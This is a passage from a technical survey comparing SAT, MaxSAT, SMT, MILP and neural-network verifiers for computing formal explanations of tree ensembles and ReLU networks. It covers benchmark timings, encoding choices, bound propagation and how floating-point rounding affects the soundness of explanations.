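| ann-thyroid | 21 | 3 | 504 | 2,780 | 0.13 (2.78) | 0.11 (0.49) |
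| ecoli | 7 | 5 | 1,499 | 11,404 | 1.39 (8.68) | 0.84 (1.30) |
| biodegradation | 41 | 2 | 914 | 5,990 | 14.70 (234.08) | 2.31 (5.28) |
| pendigits | 16 | 10 | 4,499 | 60,198 | 29.45 (125.78) | 3.99 (5.57) |
| spambase | 57 | 2 | 1,338 | 9,652 | 42.78 (439.87) | 10.13 (41.87) |
| vowel | 13 | 11 | 5,771 | 102,611 | 60.50 (464.07) | 11.94 (17.62) |
| texture | 40 | 11 | 4,576 | 82,625 | 150.86 (1,481.71) | 24.68 (40.57) |

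Formula size is a poor guide to solving time. On the vowel data, the MaxSAT encoding has 18 times as many clauses as the SMT encoding has assertions, but MaxSAT was five times faster. The two counts don't measure the same thing, since a single assertion can contain the sum of 50 trees. MaxSAT also had to handle up to ten rival classes separately, while Z3 handled them in one formula.

SMT was often faster on easy inputs. On ann-thyroid, it was the fastest method for 80% of inputs, but a few slow cases made its average slightly worse than MaxSAT's. The pattern is clearer on biodegradation, where SMT took between 0.33 seconds and nearly four minutes per explanation, while MaxSAT took between 1 and 5.3 seconds. This fits the earlier point that long sums are hard for SMT solvers.

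The overall averages depend heavily on the three hardest datasets, texture, vowel and spambase, which account for about 83% of the total SMT time. MaxSAT had a lower average time than SMT on every dataset. On the 15 datasets where MaxSAT took at least a tenth of a second on average, it was between 1.2 and 7.4 times faster.

Part of this lead comes from reusing work between checks. When Izza and colleagues switched off this reuse in 2026, the MaxSAT explainer became slower on 98.6% of inputs. Reuse made it 2.6 times faster on average, so without it a fivefold lead over SMT might shrink to about twofold. The experiments therefore compare two complete explainers that differ in more than their encodings.

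Ignatiev and colleagues also timed the sampling-based tool Anchor. It took 10.2 seconds on average, so on these models, computing an explanation with a proof typically took no longer than finding one by sampling. Anchor was still the fastest of the three methods on 56% of the vowel inputs.

The results for contrastive explanations are more mixed. In the 2026 experiments, SMT could match or beat MaxSAT on small datasets with two classes, where changing a single feature was often enough to change the prediction. On larger datasets with many classes, SMT often exceeded the 300-second limit, while MaxSAT finished consistently. Trying recent winners first cut MaxSAT's average time from 24.36 to 3.54 seconds on waveform-40 and from 19.44 to 2.59 seconds on waveform-21.

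### What the CPLEX test leaves open

Ignatiev and colleagues also tried the MILP solver CPLEX, but it was so much slower than Z3 that they left it out of their results. Izza and colleagues did the same in 2026, and concluded that SMT typically outperforms MILP on tree ensembles because these models produce so many Boolean variables.

The test doesn't support such a broad conclusion, because CPLEX received the SMT encoding, which suits a MILP solver badly. In that encoding, a leaf with value w that an input reaches by passing tests p and q becomes the implication (p ∧ q) → r = w, where r is the tree's contribution. If the solver converts it into big-M constraints, the upper limit on r becomes

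r ≤ w + M(2 − p − q)

where M is at least the difference between w and the largest leaf value in the tree. At p = q = 0.5, the right-hand side is w + M, so the constraint allows r to reach the largest leaf value. The same happens on every path with two or more tests, and the lower limits fail in the same way. If every path in every tree has at least two tests, the relaxation can set all test variables to one half. It can then give each of the rival's trees its best leaf and each of the predicted class's trees its worst.

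The MILP formulation described earlier, with one variable per leaf, avoids this. When all tests are set to one half, its relaxation can't assign the whole input to the best leaf. A fair evaluation of MILP would use a formulation of this kind. Ignatiev and colleagues cite several approaches that give the large sums directly to a MILP solver, including one by Parmentier and Vidal from 2021, but did not run any of them.

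In 2023, Audemard and colleagues wrote a MILP encoding for boosted regression trees, which predict a number instead of a class. Its explanations guarantee that the prediction stays within a chosen interval. Izza and colleagues say that this work did not compare the encoding with SMT or MaxSAT. They left PyXAI, Audemard and colleagues' toolkit, out of their own experiments because a 2025 validation study had found incorrect and redundant explanations in its output.

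### Random forests

Forests with majority voting have the simplest totals, since every vote counts the same. Izza and Marques-Silva tested their SAT encoding in 2021 on 31 datasets, using forests of 100 trees with depths of 3 to 6. The average time per explanation was below one second on all but two datasets, according to the results reprinted by Izza and colleagues.

| Dataset | Features | Classes | Clauses | Average features in explanation | Average time (seconds) |
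|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phoneme | 5 | 2 | 49,840 | 3.0 | 0.09 |
| sonar | 60 | 2 | 20,537 | 36.0 | 0.09 |
| magic | 10 | 2 | 66,776 | 6.0 | 0.14 |
| pendigits | 16 | 10 | 59,922 | 9.9 | 0.94 |
| vowel | 13 | 11 | 88,696 | 8.1 | 1.15 |
| karhunen | 64 | 10 | 70,224 | 35.2 | 2.78 |

The formulas for magic and karhunen are similar in size, but karhunen took 20 times as long. The number of classes seems to matter more than the number of clauses. With two classes, the encoding compares one count with a fixed number. With ten, it compares the classes' counts with each other, and the solver chooses the rival class.

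On the vowel data, the majority-vote forest took 1.15 seconds per explanation with SAT, and the boosted trees took 11.94 seconds with MaxSAT. Equal votes are easier to handle than arbitrary weights, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights, because the forest has 100 trees and the boosted model has 550 (50 for each of 11 classes).

These fast results don't apply to ordinary scikit-learn forests, which use weighted votes. The experiments required a modified version of the library in which each tree casts a single vote.

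The 2026 experiments compared SMT and MaxSAT on such weighted forests, with 50 trees per class. MaxSAT was faster on most datasets and several times faster on average. SMT was about as fast on simple inputs but timed out on some models with many classes. MaxSAT took less than 30 seconds even on karhunen, pendigits and texture.

SMT did better on contrastive explanations of weighted forests than on abductive ones. Izza and colleagues suggest that this depends on how often the solver finds a counterexample. The search for a contrastive explanation produces many counterexamples, and the solver can start the next check from the last one. In the search for an abductive explanation, more checks prove that no counterexample exists, and the team found that Z3 then gained little from its earlier work.

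The SAT encoding for majority-vote forests can also be used to check robustness and fairness. The robustness check, which determines whether changing a few features can change a prediction, took at most 2.7 seconds on average on any of the 31 datasets. The fairness check, like the one for logic gate networks, looks for two people who differ only in protected attributes but get different predictions. It found such pairs for the Adult, COMPAS and Ricci models and proved that none exist for the German Credit model. Each fairness check took less than half a second, including building the formula.

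Izza and colleagues recommend SAT and MaxSAT for trees of depth 6 or less, with up to 100 trees per class. They expect the formulas to become unmanageable at depths of about 8 to 10, but this is an extrapolation, since their experiments stop at depth 6. Deeper trees would also enlarge an SMT or MILP encoding.

### Smallest contrastive explanations

The results so far are for explanations of any size. Izza and colleagues also measured how searching for a smallest contrastive explanation affects explanation size and running time, for all three kinds of ensemble. The table gives the average number of features per explanation and the average time in seconds.

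| Model | Any contrastive explanation | Smallest contrastive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| majority-vote forests | 3.00 features, 0.31 s | 1.79 features, 1.55 s |
| weighted forests | 3.31 features, 3.51 s | 1.66 features, 18.10 s |
| boosted trees | 1.88 features, 1.30 s | 1.52 features, 4.30 s |

For boosted trees, the ordinary search already found a smallest explanation for 82.6% of the inputs. The optimisation mainly shortened the long explanations, reducing the share with five or more features from 7.5% to 0.7%. The gain was larger for weighted forests, particularly on karhunen, where the average size fell from 8.14 to 1.46 features.

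OR-Tools, Google's optimisation toolkit, was the best solver for this problem, though not in the earlier experiments. Because the objective now counts features, the comparison between the two classes has to be a hard constraint. RC2 needs that constraint as clauses, while OR-Tools accepts it as a linear inequality over 0/1 variables. With boosted trees, OR-Tools was faster on nearly all datasets, and RC2 came close to the 600-second limit on several inputs. The two performed similarly on small weighted forests, but OR-Tools was faster on larger ones. SMT with an objective did so badly in preliminary tests that Izza and colleagues did not pursue it.

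Counting changed features doesn't measure how much each one changes. Audemard and colleagues addressed this in 2024 with a MILP for boosted regression trees. Its objective favours small changes by giving each interval of a numerical feature a weight based on its distance from the current value.

### Most general explanations

An explanation can also give each feature a range instead of a single value. Many combinations of ranges may guarantee the same prediction, and Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, in *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles* (2025), look for the one that covers the largest part of the feature space. If Eⱼ is the range for feature j and s(Eⱼ) is the share of the feature's domain that it covers, they maximise

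Σⱼ log s(Eⱼ)

The product of the shares is the fraction of the feature space covered. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum that a solver can use as its objective. A feature outside the explanation keeps its full domain, so it adds zero to the sum.

The method is another hitting-set loop. One solver proposes the ranges with the highest coverage, and another searches them for a counterexample. If it finds one, the first solver receives a constraint that excludes it. In the Iris model, the virginica flower has a petal length of 5.0, a sepal width of 3.2 and a petal width of 2.0. Suppose petal length runs from 1 to 7, sepal width from 2 to 4.5 and petal width from 0 to 2.5. The loop could then run as follows:

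1. The first proposal is the whole feature space. The checker finds a flower with a petal length of 3 that is otherwise the same, so the petal-length range must start at 4.75.
2. The next proposal is every flower with petals of at least 4.75, or 37.5% of the space. The checker finds one with a sepal width of 2.5 and a petal width of 1. Either the sepal-width range must now start at 2.95 or the petal-width range at 1.7.
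3. The first option leaves 23.25% of the space and the second 12%. The solver proposes the first, and the checker finds no counterexample.

The most general explanation is therefore "petal length at least 4.75 and sepal width at least 2.95". Petal length and petal width also form a two-feature abductive explanation, but it covers only about half as much of the space.

The 2025 experiments compare three encodings for the solver that makes the proposals. The simplest MaxSAT version has one variable for every possible range of every feature, so the number of variables can grow with the square of the number of thresholds. A second MaxSAT version adds variables for the lower and upper limits of each range, which makes it much easier to exclude a counterexample. The third rewrites the second using 0/1 variables and linear constraints for the MILP solver Gurobi.

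The encodings for majority-vote forests were tested on 25 inputs from each of 12 datasets, with a limit of 15 minutes per input. The simple MaxSAT version ran out of time on 68 of the 300 inputs and the improved one on 34. Gurobi solved every input, taking about 33 seconds on average across the datasets. MaxSAT was faster on some small problems, such as those from the haberman dataset, where the improved version took 0.41 seconds and Gurobi took 0.89.

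The two formulations are almost identical, so this is a cleaner comparison of solvers than the CPLEX test. But it covers only the solver that proposes the ranges, because the trees remained in a Boolean encoding. The result suggests using a MILP solver to choose a candidate and a Boolean solver to search the trees for counterexamples.

The extra time can greatly widen an explanation. On the bupa dataset, the average explanation covered 4.20% of the feature space, compared with 0.39% for the earlier method of widening one range at a time.

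### Rule ensembles and rounded weights

Another way to speed up explanations is to train a model that is easier to explain. *Efficient Explanations for Rule Ensembles* (Hu, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2026) replaces the trees with rules such as "if petal length ≤ 2.45, add 0.38446 to setosa". A rule resembles a single path of a tree. If its conditions don't hold, it adds nothing, so the encoding doesn't need a constraint that exactly one leaf is true. Each class also has a default weight, which is −0.31356 for setosa in the paper's Iris model. The setosa flower scores −0.31356 + 0.38446 = 0.0709, and the other two species score below zero.

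Hu and colleagues trained rule ensembles and boosted trees on 21 datasets and chose the smallest models with good accuracy. The rule ensembles had 130 distinct rules on average, while the boosted trees had 401 distinct paths. Their test accuracy was almost the same, at 93.1% for the rules and 93.3% for the trees. With MaxSAT, explanations took 0.09 seconds on average for the rules and 0.72 seconds for the trees.

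They also tried writing the comparison between two classes as clauses instead of using a MaxSAT objective. To keep the formulas small, they rounded all weights to one or two decimal places. The average time fell to 0.02 seconds with two decimals and 0.01 seconds with one.

A harder test used MNIST's handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels each, and models with 10,000 to 20,000 paths or rules. The table shows the average time per explanation for five of the models. The number in brackets is how many of 100 images the solver finished within two hours, and the averages cover only those images.

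| Model | MaxSAT, full weights | SAT, two decimals | SAT, one decimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| trees of depth 6, 20 per class | 3,025 s (100) | 2,278 s (68) | 39 s (100) |
| trees of depth 4, 70 per class | 2,853 s (100) | 3,713 s (21) | 70 s (100) |
| trees of depth 4, 100 per class | 4,940 s (92) | 4,593 s (2) | 354 s (100) |
| rules with up to 4 conditions, 1,500 per class | 2,268 s (100) | 1,349 s (96) | 13 s (100) |
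| rules with up to 6 conditions, 2,000 per class | 5,168 s (67) | 1,097 s (99) | 33 s (100) |

For boosted trees, the middle column supports the original argument for MaxSAT. Even after rounding to two decimals, SAT finished only 2 to 68 of the 100 images on the seven tree models, while MaxSAT finished 87 to 100 with the full weights. For rule ensembles, SAT with two decimals was faster than MaxSAT on all six models, although it finished slightly fewer images on two of them. Formula size doesn't explain the difference, because the smallest two-decimal formula for rules has about 897,000 clauses, more than the 729,000 for the model with 70 trees of depth 4 per class, which SAT could rarely explain.

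Rounding to one decimal made explaining boosted trees 14 to 78 times faster than with MaxSAT. For an ensemble with 70 trees of depth 4 per class, the formula shrank from 729,415 clauses with two decimals to 113,632 with one. Rounding changed the test accuracy of the tree models by at most 0.1 percentage points, but the rule ensembles lost between 2.3 and 4.9 points.

As with quantized networks, the guarantee covers only the rounded model, but if that model is as accurate as the original, its owner can deploy it instead. The speedup can't be credited to SAT alone, because Hu and colleagues ran MaxSAT only on the models with unrounded weights. Rounding could make the MaxSAT problem easier too, since it gives many leaves the same weight and sets weights smaller than 0.05 in magnitude to zero.

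## ReLU networks: the encodings compared

In a ReLU network, the solver must decide whether each neuron is active or inactive, unless the bounds already determine this. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, call a neuron ambiguous if its weighted sum can be either negative or positive on the inputs that a check allows. Without ambiguous neurons, the network is linear on those inputs, and the check is as easy as for a linear model. Each ambiguous neuron can double the number of linear pieces, so 20 of them can produce about a million. The check is NP-hard in general, as *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes, although network verifiers have improved quickly in recent years.

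The number of ambiguous neurons depends on which features are free. The two-neuron network from the earlier sections has z₁ = 2x₁ − x₂ − 1, features between 0 and 3, and a second neuron that is always active. For the input (3, 1), freeing x₂ leaves z₁ between 2 and 5, so neither neuron is ambiguous. Freeing x₁ instead lets z₁ range from −2 to 4, so the solver has two cases to consider. Checks in a deletion run tend to be easy at first, when only a few features are free, and get harder as more are freed.

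### SMT against MILP on small networks

In 2018, Ignatiev and colleagues were the first to compare SMT and MILP solvers directly on this task. They trained networks with a single hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 neurons on 12 datasets with 9 to 32 features, and explained every sample by deletion. Each solver had 30 minutes per dataset. They used CPLEX for MILP and tried four SMT solvers, reporting the results of the fastest, Yices2. The table gives the average time per explanation in seconds for half of the datasets, with the worst case in brackets.

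| Dataset | Features | Yices2 (SMT) | CPLEX (MILP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| voting | 16 | 0.04 (0.10) | 0.13 (0.37) |
| heart-statlog | 13 | 0.13 (0.89) | 0.15 (0.38) |
| australian | 14 | 1.38 (17.00) | 0.33 (1.43) |
| cleve | 13 | 3.32 (60.74) | 0.32 (0.60) |
| backache | 32 | 5.08 (22.21) | 0.85 (2.75) |
| cleveland | 13 | did not finish | 0.34 (1.02) |

Ignatiev and colleagues were nearly right to conclude that MILP was consistently faster, but Yices2 had the lower average time on voting and heart-statlog. It was also at least as fast as CPLEX on the easiest input of every dataset it finished. On the hardest inputs, Yices2 took more than 15 seconds on four datasets, while CPLEX never took more than 2.75 seconds for an explanation. The pattern was similar for boosted trees.

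In the search for smallest explanations, Yices2 finished seven of the 12 datasets, two fewer than CPLEX.

The gap was much wider on MNIST. Ignatiev and colleagues trained networks with 15 or 20 neurons to tell two digits apart, such as 1 and 3. CPLEX took 52.86 seconds per explanation on average, or about 0.07 seconds for each of the 784 checks. The explanations contained 64% of the pixels on average, so a typical run had to prove about 280 times that a pixel could be dropped. None of the SMT solvers found an explanation for any image within an hour.

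Case splits alone may not explain this failure, because 20 neurons have at most about a million combinations of states, and conflicts usually rule out many at once. Each neuron also adds up 784 weighted pixels, and SMT solvers pivot on these long sums with exact fractions. This arithmetic probably explains part of the difference, but the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of the case splits.

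The results are also old and small in scale, obtained with 2018 solvers on a laptop with 8 GB of memory and networks of at most 20 hidden neurons. The SMT solvers used the encoding of Fischetti and Jo, which was designed for MILP. This is the reverse of the CPLEX test on tree ensembles, but it did less harm because an SMT solver can treat an indicator constraint as an ordinary "or". The lack of precomputed neuron bounds may have been a bigger handicap. A MILP solver computes bounds before branching, but a general SMT solver has no comparable step for whole layers of neurons.

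### Indicator constraints against big-M constraints

In 2025, Carvalho and colleagues ran CPLEX on the same networks with indicator constraints and with big-M constraints. The networks had two hidden layers of 20 neurons each, and the 12 datasets were the ones from 2018. The table shows average times in seconds for four of the datasets. Building the constraints includes computing the neuron bounds.

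| Dataset | Explanation, indicator | Explanation, big-M | Building, indicator | Building, big-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heart-statlog | 0.41 | 0.41 | 3.76 | 3.06 |
| voting | 1.02 | 1.00 | 3.62 | 3.01 |
| spect | 2.64 | 3.21 | 4.81 | 5.74 |
| backache | 11.44 | 11.39 | 5.04 | 4.78 |

The indicator version computed explanations faster on seven datasets and the big-M version on three, with two ties. Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between inputs. The big-M version took up to 18% less time to build on 11 datasets, but 19% more on spect.

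Carvalho and colleagues had expected a clearer gain from the big-M version, since it has fewer real variables and constraints. But both versions have the same 0/1 variables to branch on, and with precomputed bounds their relaxations should be equally tight. Each extra variable in the indicator version is determined by an equation, so the solver can often remove these variables before the search begins. Having fewer real variables can make each linear program a little faster to solve, but it doesn't reduce the number of branches.

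This may also explain the results of a second experiment, which used only the voting data. In networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 100 neurons, the big-M version was about 8% to 41% faster, with the largest gains in the wider networks. With two hidden layers of 10 to 40 neurons each, the advantage disappeared. In a single layer the bounds are exact, so the solver may need little branching, and its running time depends more on the time per linear program. With two layers, the running time probably depends mostly on the amount of branching.

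An explainer builds the constraints only once per network, so the shorter building time matters less as the number of explanations grows. On heart-statlog, the big-M version saves 17% of the total time for a single explanation but less than 2% for 100.

### Nearest counterfactuals

A fairer comparison of SMT and MILP would give both solvers the same neuron bounds. Mohammadi and colleagues did this in 2020 for nearest counterfactuals. Their starting point was MACE, the SMT method of Karimi and colleagues, which may never finish on a network with as few as 20 neurons. They compared it with three methods of their own:

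| Method | Search for the nearest counterfactual | Neuron bounds | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACE | halves a range of distances | none | Z3 (SMT) |
| MIP-SAT | tries growing distances, then halves the last range | recomputed for each range | Z3 (SMT) |
| MIP-EXP | same as MIP-SAT | recomputed for each range | Gurobi (MILP) |
| MIP-OBJ | minimises the distance directly | computed once for the whole domain | Gurobi (MILP) |

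MIP-SAT uses linear programs to find lower and upper bounds for every neuron. If the bounds show that a neuron is always active or always inactive, MIP-SAT replaces the "or" for that neuron with a single equation before calling Z3.

For the input (3, 1) of the two-neuron network, this means the solver never has to split on a neuron, although neuron 1 is ambiguous over the whole domain. Distance here is the largest change in any feature, and the search starts at 0.1 and doubles the distance at each step. At a distance of 0.4, x₁ lies between 2.6 and 3 and x₂ between 0.6 and 1.4. Then z₁ is at least 2.8, so both neurons are active and the network is linear. The lead of class 1 is x₁ − 2x₂ − 2, which is at most −0.2, so there is no counterfactual this close. At 0.8, both neurons are still active, but the lead can reach 0.6. Repeatedly halving the range between 0.4 and 0.8 then leads to the boundary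 at 0.5.

Mohammadi and colleagues first tested networks with two hidden layers of 10 neurons on the Adult, COMPAS and Credit datasets, using 500 inputs. All three of their methods were substantially faster than MACE, but MIP-SAT timed out on some inputs. With straight-line distance, both MILP methods could handle the Adult and Credit data, but neither SMT method could.

In further tests with wider and deeper networks, the SMT methods soon reached the largest size they could handle, while the MILP methods kept working. MIP-SAT and MIP-EXP use the same distances and compute bounds the same way, so comparing them comes closest to isolating the solver's effect. Bounds clearly helped Z3, but they didn't close the gap with the MILP methods. The published averages probably understate this gap because they include only inputs that every compared method finished.

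The two MILP methods should return equally close counterfactuals, but numerical instability in the solver sometimes prevented this. In the COMPAS tests with increasing network depth, MIP-OBJ found a counterfactual for 99.1% of inputs and MIP-EXP for 93.7%. Where both succeeded, the distances from MIP-EXP were more stable. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest using each method to check the other.

They also compared their methods with DiCE, a popular gradient-based tool that is not guaranteed to find a counterfactual or to return the closest one. On the small networks, MIP-OBJ was faster and found closer counterfactuals. DiCE scaled better on larger networks for Adult and Credit, but its counterfactuals were much further away.

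Starting with small distances doesn't help with ordinary abductive explanations, because their free features range over whole domains.

### Slicing the feature space

An explainer can still get tighter bounds by splitting the domain and checking each piece separately. *Slice and Explain* (Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) halves the ranges of up to three features, which gives at most eight pieces. A guarantee holds over the whole domain exactly when it holds in every piece, so the explanations are the same as without slicing.

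In their example, a neuron computes −x₁ + 2x₂, with x₁ between 0.2 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.5. The sum ranges from −0.3 to 0.8, so the neuron is ambiguous. After splitting the range of x₂ at 0.35, the sum is never negative in the upper half, so the encoder can remove the neuron's 0/1 variable there. In the lower half, the neuron stays ambiguous, but its upper bound falls to 0.5.

Queiroz and colleagues tested networks with two, three and four hidden layers of 16 neurons on five datasets, using CPLEX with indicator constraints. The table gives the total time in seconds to explain a fixed set of inputs. The last column gives the average share of 0/1 variables removed with three slices.

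| Dataset | 2 layers, no slices | 3 layers, no slices | 4 layers, no slices | 4 layers, 3 slices | 0/1 variables removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| australian | 32 | 150 | 6,156 | 3,867 | 23.4% |
| heart-statlog | 10 | 70 | 3,318 | 1,974 | 4.8% |
| hepatitis | 4 | 16 | 463 | 626 | 1.5% |
| auto | 13 | 56 | 387 | 460 | 0% |
| glass | 6 | 39 | 218 | 171 | 2.0% |

Slicing reduced the time by 37% on australian and 40% on heart-statlog for the deepest networks, but increased it on hepatitis and auto. With two hidden layers, slicing increased the time on every dataset.

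The effect of slicing is hard to predict. On heart-statlog, the first slice removed no additional 0/1 variables but cut the time by 26%. For the three-layer network on auto, using one slice helped, using two made things worse and using three helped again, although none of the slices removed any variables. Tighter bounds on the remaining neurons could explain some of this. But the sliced features were chosen at random and there was only one network per dataset and depth, so some of the differences may be chance.

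Depth affects the time much more than slicing does. Adding a fourth hidden layer of only 16 neurons multiplied the time by 6 to 48. On australian, even the best four-layer result with slicing took 26 times as long as the three-layer network without it.

### Widening explanations into ranges

A MILP solver can also widen an explanation's exact values into ranges, using up to two optimisations per feature. Rocha Filho and colleagues timed this in 2026 on 12 datasets, for linear classifiers and for networks with one hidden layer as wide as the input. On the blood transfusion data, which has four features, the single-pass method took an average of 0.014 seconds for the linear classifier and 0.14 seconds for the network. On the ionosphere data, which has 34 features, it took 0.10 and 1.94 seconds. The network took 10 to 20 times as long as the linear classifier on these two datasets.

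Their second method, which first widens each range part of the way, took longer, up to 4.95 seconds on the ionosphere network, but did not increase the number of samples covered there. The average explanation covered 1.01 recorded samples with either method, barely more than the one it was meant to explain. On the banknote network, which has four features, it raised the number of covered samples from 25 to 34.

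### Verifiers as explanation solvers

Dedicated neural network verifiers can handle much larger networks than a general SMT or MILP solver. Ignatiev and colleagues left them out in 2018 because deletion relies on efficient incremental solving. A general solver can keep the network loaded between checks, but a verifier typically checks one property of a network and then exits. If each startup took one second, startup alone would take about 13 minutes over the 784 checks for an MNIST image.

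This slows deletion but doesn't make its results incorrect, since deletion works with any program that answers the checks correctly. *VeriX* (2022) describes an explainer that calls the verifier Marabou for each check, with a limit of 300 seconds per call. The explainer produced explanations for fully connected and convolutional networks that classify digits and traffic signs, and for networks that process runway images.

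Starting afresh also has one advantage, because the verifier can compute tighter neuron bounds for each check.

VeriX and its successors also solve an easier problem, because they compute robust explanations, in which each free feature may move by at most ε from its original value. With ε = 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the guarantee does not cover a pixel that changes from black to white. Small ranges leave fewer neurons ambiguous, which makes the checks easier and the explanations shorter. Running times for robust explanations are therefore not comparable with those of Ignatiev and colleagues.

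### Bound propagation

Many recent verifiers rely on fast bounds on the scores. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes one such verifier, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bound propagation on graphics processors (GPUs) with branch and bound. Linear bound propagation replaces each ambiguous neuron with straight lines above and below its true output. This gives an upper bound on a rival class's lead that is linear in the features, and computing the maximum of that bound takes only a few multiplications and additions.

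In the two-neuron network with x₂ fixed at 1, the sum z₁ = 2x₁ − 2 ranges from −2 to 4. The upper edge of the triangle from the MILP section gives

y₁ ≤ 4(z₁ + 2)/6 = (4/3)x₁

The other neuron always outputs x₁ + 2, so the lead of class 1 is at most x₁/3 − 2. This bound is −1 at x₁ = 3, which proves the guarantee without a solver. If the bound is positive, the verifier splits on an ambiguous neuron and computes a new bound for each case. De Palma and colleagues' verifier uses the same bounding method and processes up to 2,000 of these cases at a time.

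These programs still use MILP in some cases. On smaller networks, α,β-CROWN switches to a MILP with neuron bounds from its own propagation. On their smallest networks, De Palma and colleagues call Gurobi before any splitting if the quick bounds fail. On harder networks, they call it only for cases with no ambiguous neurons left, because solving the remaining linear program exactly is then faster than refining the bounds.

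### Reusing work between verifier calls

*VeriX* tests one feature at a time. Its successor, described in *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024), tests groups of features and halves a group if the check fails. It also uses the verifier's bounds to order the features. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) reduces the work per check by explaining a simplified version of the network first and refining it as needed.

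FaVeX, the explainer that De Palma and colleagues built, makes the verifier itself incremental. When a check ends, FaVeX saves the final list of cases. One such list from their paper is:

- neuron 13 active
- neuron 13 inactive and neuron 11 active
- neuron 13 inactive and neuron 11 inactive

The next check starts with these three cases instead of the undivided problem. The cases still cover every input, whichever features are free, but the verifier has to bound each one again because the newly freed feature widens the ranges. A learnt clause in an SMT solver saves more work because it remains a valid conclusion, whereas FaVeX reuses only the way the problem was divided. FaVeX discards the list of cases if it becomes too long, because starting over is then faster. It usually also discards the list after a timeout, since the old cases would probably lead to another one.

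FaVeX also starts each search for counterexamples from the point where the previous search came closest to changing the prediction, and varies only the newly freed feature. It tests features in groups until a check on a single feature fails, then tests the rest one by one.

To compare the search strategies fairly, De Palma and colleagues ran all of them with the same verifier. On MNIST networks with 20 hidden neurons and ε = 0.1, testing one pixel at a time took an average of 183 seconds per explanation, and halving groups took 65 seconds. Across the networks with 20 and 100 hidden neurons, FaVeX was up to 16 times as fast as the earlier strategies. On the smallest networks, most of this gain came from the counterexample search. Gurobi solved the checks on these networks without the verifier having to split them into cases, so there were no cases to reuse.

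### When the checks time out

On larger networks, many checks end without an answer. An explainer then has to keep the feature being checked, because it has no proof that the prediction holds without that feature. The explanation still guarantees the prediction, but it may contain many unnecessary features.

De Palma and colleagues propose separating features with a known counterexample from undecided ones. Their method keeps undecided features free in later checks, so the search can vary more features when looking for counterexamples. The final explanation contains both groups. They tested it on two convolutional networks, one with about 24,600 ReLU neurons and one with about 230,000, allowing 60 seconds per check. The table gives averages per image. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs.

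| Neurons | Dataset | Standard method: pixels | Time (s) | New method: pixels with a counterexample | Undecided pixels | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24,600 | MNIST | 248 | 2,690 | 160 | 94 | 613 |
| 24,600 | CIFAR-10 | 461 | 8,984 | 210 | 252 | 1,151 |
| 230,000 | MNIST | 452 | 14,318 | 207 | 249 | 4,447 |
| 230,000 | CIFAR-10 | 731 | 25,487 | 467 | 266 | 6,533 |

The standard method found no counterexamples, so it couldn't show that any pixel in its explanations was necessary. The new method found counterexamples for between 45% and 64% of the pixels, in less than a third of the time, and its explanations were at most 3% larger.

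A counterexample here is weaker evidence that a feature is necessary than in an ordinary deletion run, because it may also change undecided features. In a nine-feature example from De Palma and colleagues, the standard method proves that feature 8 is unnecessary. The new method finds a counterexample for it, but only because an undecided feature is also free.

These checks are also easier than the large neuron counts suggest, because both networks were trained for robustness, which tends to leave few neurons ambiguous when pixels can change only slightly. Even so, explaining one photograph with the largest network took nearly two hours. The averages for that network come from only three images per dataset.

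## Floating-point arithmetic and the soundness of explanations

Rounding can make an explanation wrong even when every check finishes. Computers usually store real numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant binary digits. Single-precision (32-bit) numbers have 24 such digits (about 7 decimal digits), and double-precision (64-bit) numbers have 53 (about 16 decimal digits). After each addition or multiplication, the processor rounds the result to the nearest number it can store.

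Rounding in either the model or the solver can affect an explanation. The deployed model rounds when it computes its scores, but the encodings treat those scores as exact real numbers, except for the bit-level encodings of quantized networks. The solver may also round in its own calculations, depending on its type.

| Solver | How it calculates | Does it round? |
|---|---|---|
| SAT | with true and false only | no |
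| MaxSAT | adds and subtracts clause weights | not with integer weights, possibly with real ones |
| general SMT | with exact fractions | usually not |
| Reluplex, Marabou | with floating-point numbers | yes |
| MILP | with floating-point numbers, accepting small violations | yes |

Exact fractions remove the solver's rounding but not the model's. Suppose classes A and B have five trees each, and an input reaches leaves with these values:

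- A: 0.5, 2⁻²⁵, 2⁻²⁵, 2⁻²⁵, 2⁻²⁵
- B: 0.5, 2⁻²⁴, 0, 0, 0

The exact totals are 0.5 + 2⁻²³ for A and 0.5 + 2⁻²⁴ for B, so an exact solver correctly reports that A wins, but a single-precision program that adds from left to right predicts B. Just above 0.5, neighbouring single-precision numbers are 2⁻²⁴ apart, so 0.5 + 2⁻²⁵ lies halfway between two of them, and the usual rule for ties rounds it down to 0.5. The same happens at the next three additions, so A's total stays at 0.5, below B's total, which needs no rounding. If the program adds the small values first, A wins again.

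### What a wrong answer does to an explanation

A false counterexample makes the deletion procedure keep a feature it could have dropped. The explanation is longer than necessary, but its guarantee still holds. The explainer can detect the error by running the deployed model on the input the solver returned.

A false "no counterexample" is more serious, because it makes the explainer drop a feature that the guarantee needs. In the deletion run on the setosa flower, suppose the solver wrongly answers "unsatisfiable" when the explainer frees petal length, leaving only petal width fixed. The last check correctly finds a counterexample, so the explainer keeps petal width and returns {petal width}. This explanation is false, because a flower with the same petal width, a petal length of 3 and a sepal width of 2.5 is versicolor.

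After one such error, the features that are still fixed no longer guarantee the prediction. If the solver makes no further mistakes, it finds a counterexample in every later check, so the explainer keeps every feature it has yet to try. The resulting explanation can include many features and still not guarantee the prediction.

The guarantee depends only on the last "unsatisfiable" answer. The explainer drops no features after it, so the features fixed in that check are the final explanation. Rechecking that set once with a slower but more reliable method is therefore enough to confirm the guarantee, without repeating the whole run.

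For contrastive explanations, the two errors have the opposite effects. A false counterexample can produce a set of features that can't change the prediction, while a false "no counterexample" only leaves an unnecessary feature in the set. In the hitting-set loop, a false counterexample adds a wrong set to the list. Every later candidate must then include a feature from that set, so the final explanation may not be the smallest.

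### Tolerances in MILP solvers

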